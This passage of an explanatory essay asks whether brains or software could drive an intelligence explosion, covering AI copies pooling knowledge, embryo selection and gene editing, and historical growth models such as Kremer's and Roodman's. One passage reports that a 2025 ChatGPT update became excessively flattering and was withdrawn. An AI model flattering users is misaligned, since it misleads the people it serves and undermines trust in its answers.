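AI models usually choose their words partly at random, so copies of a model don't always give the same answer. Extra attempts can help if someone can check which answer is right, but they don't supply missing knowledge. *JFinBench* sorted models' wrong answers by cause and found that gaps in knowledge were the most common cause for most models. A customer who asked all seven companies offering Kimi K3 the same question would get answers from the same weights each time.

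If copies duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do, λ will be lower, which could change whether research accelerates. For example, if λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while β stays at 0.4, the growth exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.9, and progress slows even though the workforce can still copy itself.

Developers can make copies differ by giving them different instructions, information or further training. But training that changes their weights makes the copies harder to combine. Genewein and colleagues can imagine large groups of similar AI systems that continuously share knowledge, or a much more varied population of specialists. The similar systems would gain more from pooling what they learn, while the specialists would probably share fewer blind spots.

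### When pooling stops working

Averaging works because the same weight does the same job in every copy. Two models that learned separately may use corresponding neurons for different purposes, such as recognising French in one and spotting errors in code in the other. Averaging those neurons' weights could damage both abilities. Models with different numbers of layers may not have corresponding weights to average.

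Small differences between copies can also cause problems. Jiang and colleagues explain that if copies keep working while an update is being sent, their attempts come from an older version of the model. Some training methods therefore make the copies wait, while others correct for the difference, which adds overhead of its own. Even when two systems hold the same model, they may divide and arrange its weights differently, so the software has to match the two layouts before it can transfer anything.

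Models that can't share weights can still learn from one another's outputs. This resembles human teaching but can be much faster and more detailed. For each token in a text, a Kimi model could give a student model the probability of all 160,000 tokens in its vocabulary, whereas a human teacher usually gives one answer.

Records of someone else's experience can mislead, though. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching another agent may not reveal what caused its decisions or their results. Suppose a doctor chooses a treatment after seeing a scan that isn't in the written record. A model that learns only from the record might copy the doctor's choice without learning when it applies.

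### Learning after release

The most immediate limit is that most models don't update their weights while people use them. The Kimi K3 file that Moonshot AI published in July 2026 stays the same however many tasks its copies complete. An agent can save notes about a task for itself and other copies to read later, but this doesn't give the underlying model a new skill.

During reinforcement learning, copies of a model can pool their experience every few minutes or even seconds. After release, lessons from their work usually reach other copies only once developers have collected suitable data and trained another version. If that takes six months, developers can still copy an expert model onto every available chip immediately, but the copies won't all learn from one another until the next version.

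## Redesigning brains and redesigning software

Making a thousand copies of an engineer, or pooling what the copies learn, doesn't change how the engineer's mind works. That requires changing the mind's design, which developers routinely do with software. But brains also grow from a code, their DNA sequence, and people can now read it cheaply, choose between versions of it and edit it. If these techniques made people more intelligent, and those people then improved the techniques, biology would have its own feedback loop.

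### Pearce's biohackers

Pearce expects this loop to run mainly through adults who edit their own genes, because the route through children would be too slow to count as a "BioSingularity". These "biohackers" would start with single genes, move on to clusters, and eventually rewrite hundreds. They would also use stem cells to grow new neurons, and would reshape their skulls to make room for them. Each biohacker could then use the larger brain to plan the next enlargement.

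Pearce contrasts this with taking drugs. A drug wears off, so its benefits don't accumulate, while an edited gene stays edited and the next edit can build on it. He also thinks biohackers could produce kinds of mind that evolution can't. Natural selection moves in small steps, and the animals at every step have to survive and reproduce. Someone who edits several genes at once can skip the steps in between. Most people wouldn't need to understand the genome letter by letter, because they would use editing tools that hide the details, much as people use computers without knowing machine code.

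One of Pearce's examples shows why this could be difficult. In 1999 the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and colleagues reported giving mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they also seemed to feel more pain. Pearce imagines a person who adds the same gene and then edits a second gene, SCN9A, to dull the pain. The second edit might also have side effects, which might depend on the first edit. With 20 possible edits, there are more than a million combinations. To sort through them, the simulations Pearce relies on would need a very accurate model of how genes affect brain development and function.

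Pearce accepts that long-term randomised trials on people would take decades, and that good controls would be hard to find because everyone except identical twins is genetically unique. He expects biohackers to avoid both the trials and the regulators by experimenting on themselves.

That would remove the wait for permission, but people would still have to wait to find out what an edit does. Self-experiments also produce poor evidence. Someone who scores higher on a test after an edit may have improved through practice, and if an edit damages someone's judgement, other people may notice before they do.

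### The arithmetic of embryo selection

Embryo selection is much less ambitious than Pearce's proposal, but people can already buy it. *In vitro* fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A laboratory can read the DNA of each and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. Pearce regards IQ as a poor measure of intelligence, but it is the measure for which the biological route has figures. On average, the gain over choosing an embryo at random is

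gain = spread among embryos × accuracy of the predictor × expected maximum of *n* draws

The spread is the standard deviation among siblings, which measures how much they typically differ from their average. The accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual values, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one. The last term is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* embryos typically exceeds the average. For ten embryos it is 1.54.

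The best-known calculation is in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated 10 million couples and used a spread of 7.5 IQ points, near the low end of a plausible range of 7 to 11. With perfect prediction and ten embryos, the gain is 7.5 × 1 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points.

We would expect a spread of 7.5 points if genes accounted for half the variation in IQ and half of that genetic variation occurred between siblings. "Perfect" prediction then means knowing exactly what an embryo's genes contribute to IQ, but not the adult's IQ, which also depends on upbringing, illness and luck.

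### What today's predictors can do

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that screening embryos with real predictors, which were far from perfect, would gain about 2.5 IQ points. Karavani and colleagues also tested scores for height, which were better than those for IQ, on 28 large families with grown children. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families and was shorter than the family's average in five. Shai Carmi, one of the researchers, thought larger gains might be possible in 20 years or so, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*.

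Companies now claim larger gains. *How to Make Superbabies*, an enthusiastic account of genetic enhancement, puts the benefit of Heliospect's service at 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mainly on the number of embryos. In September 2026 another company, Nucleus Genomics, published a model that uses about 7 million genetic variants. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports an expected difference of 14.3 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. But parents who don't select would rarely get the lowest-scoring embryo, and the expected gain over an average one is half as large, about 7.2 points.

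Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings from UK Biobank, a large medical database. Comparing siblings is a better test than comparing strangers. Parents who did well at school may give their children both their genes and a house full of books, so a score can predict differences between families without the genes causing them. Siblings share a home, and chance largely determines which of their parents' genes each inherits.

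The model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability between siblings, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.44, the square root of 0.19. If siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 10.6 points, the formula gives a gain of 10.6 × 0.44 × 1.54, close to the company's figure. (The spread is larger than 7.5 because it includes differences that genes don't cause.) The table compares Nucleus's predictions with perfect knowledge of the genes under Shulman and Bostrom's assumption:

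| Number of embryos | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Gain with perfect prediction (IQ points) | Gain with Nucleus's claimed accuracy (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 15.1 |

Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, and a round of IVF usually produces far fewer than 100.

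These are also averages, and the result for any one family is very uncertain. With an accuracy of 0.44, if two embryos both grew up, the one with the higher score would have the higher IQ only about 64% of the time. The National Advertising Division, which American advertisers set up to regulate themselves, concluded in September 2026 that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine decided in December 2025 that there was too little evidence of safety and effectiveness to offer polygenic screening to patients. Live Science (2026) points out that no agreed standard exists for how accurate a predictor must be. No one has yet followed children selected for intelligence into adulthood.

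Better predictors could raise the gain, but probably not by much. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that selecting from ten embryos would add 9 points if the score captured the full contribution of common genetic variants. Rarer variants could raise this ceiling somewhat. A gain of 7.2 points per generation is about what the Flynn effect, the general rise in IQ scores, adds in 24 years. It would matter to a society, but on its own it would not produce anything like an intelligence explosion.

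### Several generations in a laboratory

Repeating the selection many times could have a much larger effect. Carl Shulman described how to do this in 2009. Scientists would:

1. Select the embryos with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which would mature within six months.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat the process until the genetic changes were large enough.

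This is iterated embryo selection. In an abstract that appears in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow calls a similar process "in vitro eugenics" and notes that scientists could go through several human generations without anyone being born.

Human genes may leave a lot of room to raise intelligence. As a simplified example, suppose intelligence depends on 10,000 genetic variants, each with a better and a worse form, and everyone has an even chance of getting either. Most people would have close to 5,000 of the better forms, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with 5,500 would be ten standard deviations above average, far beyond anyone who has ever lived, and would still have the worse form of the other 4,500. This would take a very unlikely combination of existing genes, but no new ones.

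*Iterated embryo selection* suggests that the method could in theory raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations. *SRG 4*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, describes the possibility that genetic technologies could produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone in history. *New Paper* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, suggests that iterated selection might be the only way besides brain emulation to increase human intelligence enough to change the prospects for safe AI.

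If every cycle added 7.2 points, ten cycles would add 72 points in about five years. The real gain would probably be smaller, because selection uses up genetic variation, leaving less to select from in later cycles. Scientists would also have to avoid inbreeding, either by starting with many donors or by using some of the selection to remove harmful genes. Either way, the children would be less closely related to the couple raising them, who might find that unappealing.

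The predictor may also fail. It was trained on data from ordinary people, and after ten cycles it would be scoring combinations of genes unlike any in that data. Dog breeders can watch each litter grow up before choosing parents for the next, but iterated selection would go through ten generations before anyone could observe an adult from the first. If the score favoured a variant that raised test results at 20 but caused illness at 40, each cycle could make that variant more common without anyone noticing.

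For now, the missing step is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists have produced live mice from eggs grown this way, but no human babies. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* describes the human version as something that would expand the choice of embryos but that clinics cannot yet use. Even if the technique worked for only one generation, it would help ordinary embryo selection by supplying hundreds of embryos instead of a handful.

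### Waiting for the children to grow up

Enhanced children can't help find a better way to enhance the next generation until they have grown up and trained as scientists. This feedback loop is much slower than the six-month laboratory cycles, which sound nearly as fast as the development of new AI models.

Ten laboratory cycles might take five years, and pregnancy, childhood and training another 25. The loop's generation time would then be 30 years, not six months. Making the laboratory work twice as fast would shorten the loop by only two and a half years, and even instant laboratory cycles would leave 25 years. Very intelligent children might finish their education early but would still need perhaps two decades before doing important research.

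Enhancement could still improve quickly in the meantime, because unenhanced people would keep working on it. More data and better software raised the estimated gain from embryo selection from 2.5 points in 2019 to 7.2 in 2026, if Nucleus's figures are right. As with early computers, this progress came from people outside the loop, none of whom embryo selection had made more intelligent.

Enhanced scientists might work on AI instead of genetics. MIRI's article raised the possibility that iterated selection would bring forward advanced AI, because more intelligent people would also be better AI researchers. They would have a strong reason to choose AI, since they could test a new system within a month but would have to wait 30 years for another generation of people. A biological explosion could then become a computing explosion after one round.

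Editing embryos could do more than selection, but it would not remove the delay either. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects to companies that call selection "genetic optimization", because choosing an embryo changes none of its genes. Editing could add a variant that neither parent carries. *SRG 4* also mentions "spell-checking", which would correct the many small mutations in every genome. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, argues that editing embryos tightens the feedback between culture and biological evolution. This is true compared with natural selection, but an edited embryo would still take as long as any other to become a scientist.

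### Editing adults

This is why Pearce's biohackers matter so much to the biological case. If an adult could make an edit, see its effects within a year and use the improvement to design the next edit, the loop would be about 30 times as fast as the one through children. It would still be slower than most changes to software, but might be fast enough to challenge the claim that only computers could have an intelligence explosion within years.

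There is much less evidence that this would work. Tsien's mice had the extra gene from the beginning of life, so they don't show that adding it to an adult brain would have the same effect. The researchers also tested learning and memory in mice, which is very different from testing general ability in people. No experiment has shown that gene editing makes healthy adults more intelligent.

Adult editing also faces problems that embryo editing avoids. An edit to a newly fertilised egg can reach every cell that grows from it, whereas an adult already has almost 100 billion neurons. Pearce cites possible future machines that could inject genetic material into 100,000 cells at a time. Treating every neuron would take about a million batches, and the injections would have to be done inside a living brain. Some variants probably affect intelligence by guiding how the brain forms, so changing them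 at age 40 may be too late. Since most variants have tiny effects, a noticeable gain might require hundreds of edits in a large share of the relevant cells.

So embryo selection, the biological method with the best evidence, has a very slow loop. Adult editing would have the fastest loop, but there is hardly any evidence that it would work. It could still prove possible, since biologists might find a few genes with large effects or a way to make old brains learn like young ones. At present, though, it is a hypothesis, whereas programs that edit other programs already exist.

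### Brain implants

An implant avoids the need to change billions of cells. Surgeons have implanted electrodes that let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech by trying to move or talk. These devices restore lost abilities, and there is no good evidence that they raise general ability in anyone.

According to a comment in the discussion of *SRG 4*, Bostrom's view is that such interfaces don't seem to help healthy people much. A healthy person can already use a computer by looking at a screen and typing, without the risks of surgery. The brain's pace may also limit people more than the connection does, as the earlier bandwidth comparison suggested.

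An implant that did some of the thinking itself could make more difference. If its chip handled mathematics, for instance, its owner might become a better mathematician with every upgrade. But then most of the improvement would come from electronics and software, while the brain stayed the same. Such combinations of brain and chip, which Pearce welcomes, would help people who want to keep up with machines, but they would be weak evidence that brains could have an intelligence explosion without computers.

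### Changing a program

Bostrom, in a passage reprinted by AI Impacts, uses the example of a brain emulation to show how much easier software is to edit. Researchers could add neurons to one area of the emulated cortex, or make the existing ones more excitable, and see what happened. Doing the same to a living brain would be far harder, even though the two have the same design.

The same advantage applies to AI systems. A developer can make a hundred copies of a model, change one thing in each, give them all the same test overnight and delete the 99 that did worst. An unchanged copy serves as a nearly perfect control, which Pearce says human trials lack. A person who takes a reasoning test twice may do better the second time because of practice, but developers can restore a model to its state before the test.

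Failed changes to software are easy to undo. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began replacing it with the previous version three days later. A second gene edit might reverse a harmful one, but it would not necessarily restore brain cells that had died or connections that had changed.

Developers can often make and test a small change to software within hours. Training a large new model takes months, which is still short compared with a childhood.

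Developers can also make changes that have no biological equivalent. Bostrom notes that people can see and can understand speech without effort because their brains have specialised machinery for both, but they have to do engineering or business planning with slower, general-purpose thinking. An artificial mind could have specialised machinery for those tasks too.

### Would a digital mind be missing something?

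Pearce doesn't dispute these advantages. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), he objects that a digital computer would never have a complete mind to improve.

Pearce reserves the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" for a mind that understands conscious experience as well as logic and mathematics. He thinks digital computers have no experiences, so they could not know what pain is or explore unfamiliar states of consciousness, however fast they calculated. He suspects that consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain, a view he admits is not mainstream. The physicist Max Tegmark has estimated that such effects would break down within about 10^−13 seconds, while a neuron's electrical pulse lasts about ten billion times as long.

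Even if Pearce is right about consciousness, computers might still have an intelligence explosion. He lists six abilities that a full-spectrum superintelligence needs, and agrees that faster computers will clearly improve one of them, the rule-following reasoning that IQ tests measure. He also calls this ability indispensable to mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences, which people use to design better computers. A machine with no experiences could therefore keep improving its successors, and Chalmers's argument requires only some capacity that amplifies itself. The machine might lack much of what Pearce values in a mind, including any understanding of suffering, but nothing in his argument shows that it would stop getting better at research.

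### Opening the file without understanding it

A more practical objection is that people can have access to an AI system's code without knowing how the system thinks. Developers write and understand the program that trains a neural network, but training sets the network's weights. Anyone can open the file that contains Kimi K3 and change any of its 2.8 trillion weights, but nobody knows what most of them do. In that sense, a large model is more like a genome than an ordinary program, which its programmers can usually explain line by line.

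This makes changes riskier. OpenAI's tests did not stop the release of the flattering version of ChatGPT, although the company had built the model and could inspect every part of it. An AI system trying to improve its own weights would face the same difficulty, because it does not automatically understand what they mean.

But biologists don't understand genomes well enough to design minds either. Polygenic scores predict intelligence from patterns in the data, usually without showing what each genetic variant does in the brain. Embryo selection can work without that knowledge, just as farmers bred better cattle long before anyone knew about DNA. Poor understanding is therefore a problem for both brains and software, but they differ in how quickly people can learn from trying things.

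Developers can improve software by trial and error even when they know too little for experiments on people to be practical. Suppose only one change in a thousand improves a system, and no one can predict which. If each change takes an hour to test on one computer, a thousand computers would find about one improvement an hour. With a thousand volunteers and tests that take 20 years, researchers would find about one improvement every 20 years, and most of the volunteers would have undergone a useless or harmful edit.

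Trained networks are also easier to study than brains. Researchers can record the activity of every artificial neuron, switch off any of them and run the same input again. Neuroscientists can't yet do this with a whole brain. This access removes one of the main obstacles to understanding a network, though it doesn't by itself explain how the network works.

Trial and error helps less when each trial is expensive. Developers can't train a thousand full-sized models to find one better design, so they try ideas on small models first, and some ideas that work there fail at full size. Trial and error also works only as well as the test used to judge the results. Developers can check within minutes whether a program runs faster. They may have to wait much longer to find out whether a model has become better at choosing which scientific questions are worth ten years of work, even if they can edit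 the model in an afternoon.

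## Population and ideas in human history

Human societies have become far more capable without anyone redesigning the human brain. Perhaps 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BC, and nearly all of them lived by hunting and gathering. Now there are more than 8 billion people, and some of them build particle accelerators. Growth also sped up over that period, which makes human history the best candidate for an explosion that has already happened without computers.

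The usual explanation is a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and more output feeds more people. The loop works because people can share an idea without using it up. A plough can work only one field at a time, but once someone has invented the plough, a thousand villages can make their own.

### More knowledge with the same brains

A capable brain was not enough to start rapid progress. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that technology advanced extremely slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, therefore distinguish an individual's intelligence, which they say has not changed much, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with aids such as tools.

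Techne can grow only if people keep what earlier generations learned, which is Tomasello's cultural ratchet. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a simple model of when the ratchet holds. Everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most of them do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average change in skill per generation is

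change = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, a is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy, and b is how much learners' results vary. If a is seven times b, skill rises in groups of more than about 600 people and falls in smaller ones, where losses from imperfect copying outweigh new inventions.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, where a few thousand people lived in isolation for about 10,000 years and stopped making bone tools. Some archaeologists reject this explanation because people may also abandon tools they no longer need. Laboratory evidence is easier to interpret. Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues asked volunteers to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software, then pass advice to the next "generation". Over ten generations, skill rose among volunteers who could learn from five predecessors but not among those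 who could learn from only one, although neither group had better brains.

### Kremer's million years

The economist Michael Kremer modeled the loop mathematically in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. He also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises until people have just enough to live on.

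Technology doesn't have to improve much to support many more people. If land accounts for a third of output, twice as many people on the same land produce about 1.6 times as much. Technology that is 26% better makes up the difference. Putting the two assumptions together gives

dp/dt = kp²

where p is population. The growth exponent is 2, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

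Kremer tested this with 37 estimates of world population and its growth, beginning in 1 million BC. He found that each extra billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and that population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The table compares some of his figures with growth exactly proportional to population:

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year until the next estimate | Growth if exactly proportional |
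|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

The fit is much worse in some periods. Population stagnated in the thirteenth century, when the Mongols invaded China, and fell in the fourteenth, when the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans.

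Something other than population could have made growth speed up, so Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the much smaller Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have advanced further. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. Everyone on Flinders Island had died out. Kremer calculates that the four regions still inhabited would fall into this order by chance only one time in 24.

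That is suggestive, but the regions differed in more than population. The Old World had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, and people had reached the Americas much later than Africa or Asia. Four regions are too few to separate these influences.

Kremer's result can hold even if ideas get harder to find. If each person's inventions add a constant amount to technology instead of a constant percentage, population growth still rises with population p, but only in proportion to p^(2/3). The loop can continue despite diminishing returns because a small improvement in technology supports many more people.

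### One curve or several jumps

Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in 1960. They extended the curve and announced, apparently in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow before the end of the 1960s.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, proposed a different reading of the record, in which growth was roughly exponential for long periods and occasionally jumped to a much faster rate. He used estimates of world output instead of population, since output has grown faster than population in the last century or two. His preferred version has three modes:

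| Mode | Time for output to double | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single hyperbola, although a model with more adjustable numbers normally fits better. If the next jump were as large as earlier ones, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson suggests that a new mode might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or has a certain technology.

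The table shows only two jumps between modes, and the industrial figure already looks doubtful. The model implies that in 2020, halfway through the transition, output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years, but the most recent doubling, ending in 2019, took 19 years.

That last figure comes from David Roodman's 2020 analysis for Open Philanthropy. Roodman returned to a single accelerating curve but added random shocks. Using output since 10,000 BC, he estimated a growth exponent of about 1.55, which means each doubling of output raises the percentage growth rate by 46%. When he ran the fitted model forward from 2019, output almost always reached infinity, with a median date of 2047. Roodman didn't take the date literally. He concluded that the economy is unstable over the long run and might collapse instead of exploding, for instance if growth exhausted natural resources.

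He also found problems with the single curve when he tested it. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated futures. Growth was also faster than the model predicted up to 1870 and 1913, and it has been slower than predicted since 1990. The Industrial Revolution therefore looks more like a break with the past than a random fluctuation around a smooth curve.

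### How much the ancient figures can bear

World population figures for dates as early as 5000 BC are estimates, because nobody took a count. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates Kremer used for most dates before 1900: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Output is even harder to estimate. Roodman calculates the first figure in his series by multiplying 4 million people by $400 each, an estimate of what people need to survive. Output data for most of history are therefore mainly population data in another form.

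Studies that agree may also share sources. Hanson started from the economist Brad DeLong's output series, which relies on earlier population estimates, and Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, took population figures directly from Kremer. DeLong (1998) warns that population estimates can agree closely and still be wrong. One estimate for around 5000 BC is eight times the others.

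Kremer argues that random errors would tend to hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. But an error at one important date could create or remove an acceleration. On Kremer's main figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% from then until 1600, about twice as fast. Those figures put the population in AD 1 at 170 million, but his appendix also lists estimates by the demographer John Durand, whose range for that date has a midpoint of 300 million. With that midpoint, growth was about 0.043% a year before AD 1 and, on Durand's figures, 0.035% from then until 1500, so the acceleration over those centuries disappears.

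In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel rejected the claim that the economy's growth rate was proportional to its size. He also collected radiocarbon evidence that farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions. Roodman replied that proportionality isn't essential, since any growth exponent above 1 eventually produces a singularity. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and wrote that "the data are so bad" that sophisticated mathematics might add little.

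Growth was almost certainly faster in 1900 than in 1500, and faster in 1500 than in the Stone Age. The data are too poor to show whether it accelerated steadily, as we would expect from a self-amplifying loop, or in a few jumps, each with its own causes.

### Why the acceleration stopped

World output took about 1,000 years to double in the first millennium and 15 years in the period ending in 1975, according to *Hyperbolic growth*. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was even slower.

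Children take years to be born and grow up, so population cannot adjust immediately when technology improves, although Kremer assumed in his equations that it does. Once technology was improving faster than population could grow, average incomes rose, and as they did, people began to have fewer children. Economists call this fall in births, together with the earlier fall in death rates, the demographic transition. Schooling made children more expensive, women with paid work gave up more income to raise them, and parents who expected their children to survive needed fewer births. Roodman notes that the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

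People continued to have ideas, but extra output now went into larger houses and better medicine instead of more people. This broke the feedback loop between population and ideas.

Human reproduction would have limited the acceleration anyway. If every couple raised eight children to adulthood and a generation lasted 28 years, population would double every 14 years. No amount of food could make it double every year. A feedback loop that depends on human births therefore can't produce explosive growth within a few years, although it might have kept accelerating for much longer than it did.

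### Eighteen times the effort

Income per person in the richest countries has grown fairly steadily since 1900, at about 2% a year. Growth continued as families shrank partly because societies moved a larger share of their people into research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues compared this research effort with its results.

Semiconductors are a famous example of falling research productivity. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The percentage improvement per researcher fell by nearly 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

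These figures don't rule out explosive growth. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the number of transistors, so the returns to research effort were about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If a chip with twice as many transistors could have done twice as much chip research, and factories had kept pace, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity.

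Chip progress didn't accelerate like that because better chips did not create more chip designers, as in the Intel example. The economy as a whole looks much less promising than semiconductors, since Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply returns of only about a third. A feedback loop might accelerate in one unusually productive field but slow down if it had to improve everything at once.

### Could output buy minds again?

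AI could repair the broken link, because a company can spend its income on more machine labour without waiting for anyone to grow up. The earlier formula for the growth exponent, 1 − β + λ*e*, makes the change easier to see. Here *e* is the percentage of extra labour that comes from technology that is 1% better. If land accounts for a third of output, *e* is 3 in Kremer's world. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4:

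| Who does the research | Extra labour from 1% better technology | Growth exponent |
|---|---|---|
| People in a society at subsistence | 3% | 2.4 |
| People in a rich society | about 0% | 0.6 |
| AI on a fixed set of chips | 1% | 1.2 |

"Technology" means farming methods in the top row and efficient AI software in the bottom one, so the sizes of the exponents can't be compared across rows. Each exponent can still be compared with the threshold of 1. It rises above 1 when the supply of labour starts responding and falls below 1 when the supply stops responding. If the gains also paid for more chips, *e* would be higher than 1 for AI too.

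Roodman reaches a similar conclusion with a toy economy that reinvests its output in labour, capital, skills and technology. All four start at 1, as does output. After one generation each has doubled and output is 4, because there are twice as many inputs and each is twice as productive. The next two generations bring output to 36 and then 1,764. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

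Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* also argues that growth can accelerate when enough of an economy's inputs are things that output can buy. But it lists objections, including that growth of 30% a year would be far above anything on record and that some work may be hard to automate. If a tenth of all work still required people and had no substitute, then even with unlimited AI labour, moving everyone into that tenth would raise output only tenfold. After that, growth would again depend on the number of people.

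### Is civilisation already improving itself?

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet uses the long history of shared knowledge to argue against expecting an explosion from AI. He argues that most of our ability to solve problems lies outside our heads, in books, tools, computers and institutions. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago could not have done much science. He concludes that civilisation is the system that improves itself, and that a better brain is only one part of it. Civilisation has been improving itself for a long time, he adds, yet scientific progress is roughly linear. Physics, for example, advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, although many more physicists were working in the later period.

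In a related argument, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2021 that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of human civilisation as a whole, not of individuals (quoted in de Vries, *Until Its Time Comes*). This counts against the idea of one machine improving itself in isolation. It is a weaker objection to millions of AI systems that use the same libraries and laboratories as people and build on one another's work, since they would form something like a civilisation themselves.

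Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, tried to explain linear progress by simulating a field with 100 possible discoveries, each of random importance and difficulty. Researchers arrived one after another, and each made the most important set of remaining discoveries that a career's worth of effort allowed. On average, the first scored 801 points for impact, the second 310 and the third 246. If returns fall this way, a field needs ever more researchers to keep progressing at the same pace.

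The same essay models an AI that uses each discovery to speed up its search for the next. The AI stagnates only because Chollet assumes that each discovery is worth a fixed fraction less than the last. Its total knowledge then approaches a limit, as the sum of gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on does. The simulation doesn't establish that assumption for science as a whole, because a field with 100 discoveries is bound to run out of them. Chollet allows new fields to open up, but he models them as coming from a finite pool too.

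Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). To the claim that self-improving systems advance linearly in practice, he replied that world output has grown exponentially on almost any timescale. This refutes the general claim but not the claim that physics advances linearly, because output can double many times while our understanding of nature advances steadily. There is also no agreed unit for measuring understanding.

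Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has advanced linearly, but he blames this on wasteful bureaucracies, slow communication between people, and the need for every newborn to learn from scratch. He mentions a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people who discussed their moves online. The game illustrates how poorly people can combine their thinking, though a single game is weak evidence. He also guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast would make progress perhaps 50 times as fast, even if they could run no new experiments in physics or biology.

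His most striking example is AlphaGo Zero, which overtook centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go after playing against itself for three days. A culture may need generations to discover something that a machine can discover quickly. But chemists and biologists can't simulate their subjects as exactly as a computer can simulate Go.

The disagreement is mainly about why research has needed more and more people. AI systems that can copy what they know should escape much of the problem if the main reason is that people forget, retire and explain things slowly, but they will face the same difficulty if the remaining discoveries are simply harder. The historical data can't show which explanation is right, because until recently every researcher was human. Chollet himself thinks AI can be useful for research. The Decoder reports that he has founded a laboratory, NDEA, to build AI that speeds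 up scientific progress.

### What carries over to a faster substrate

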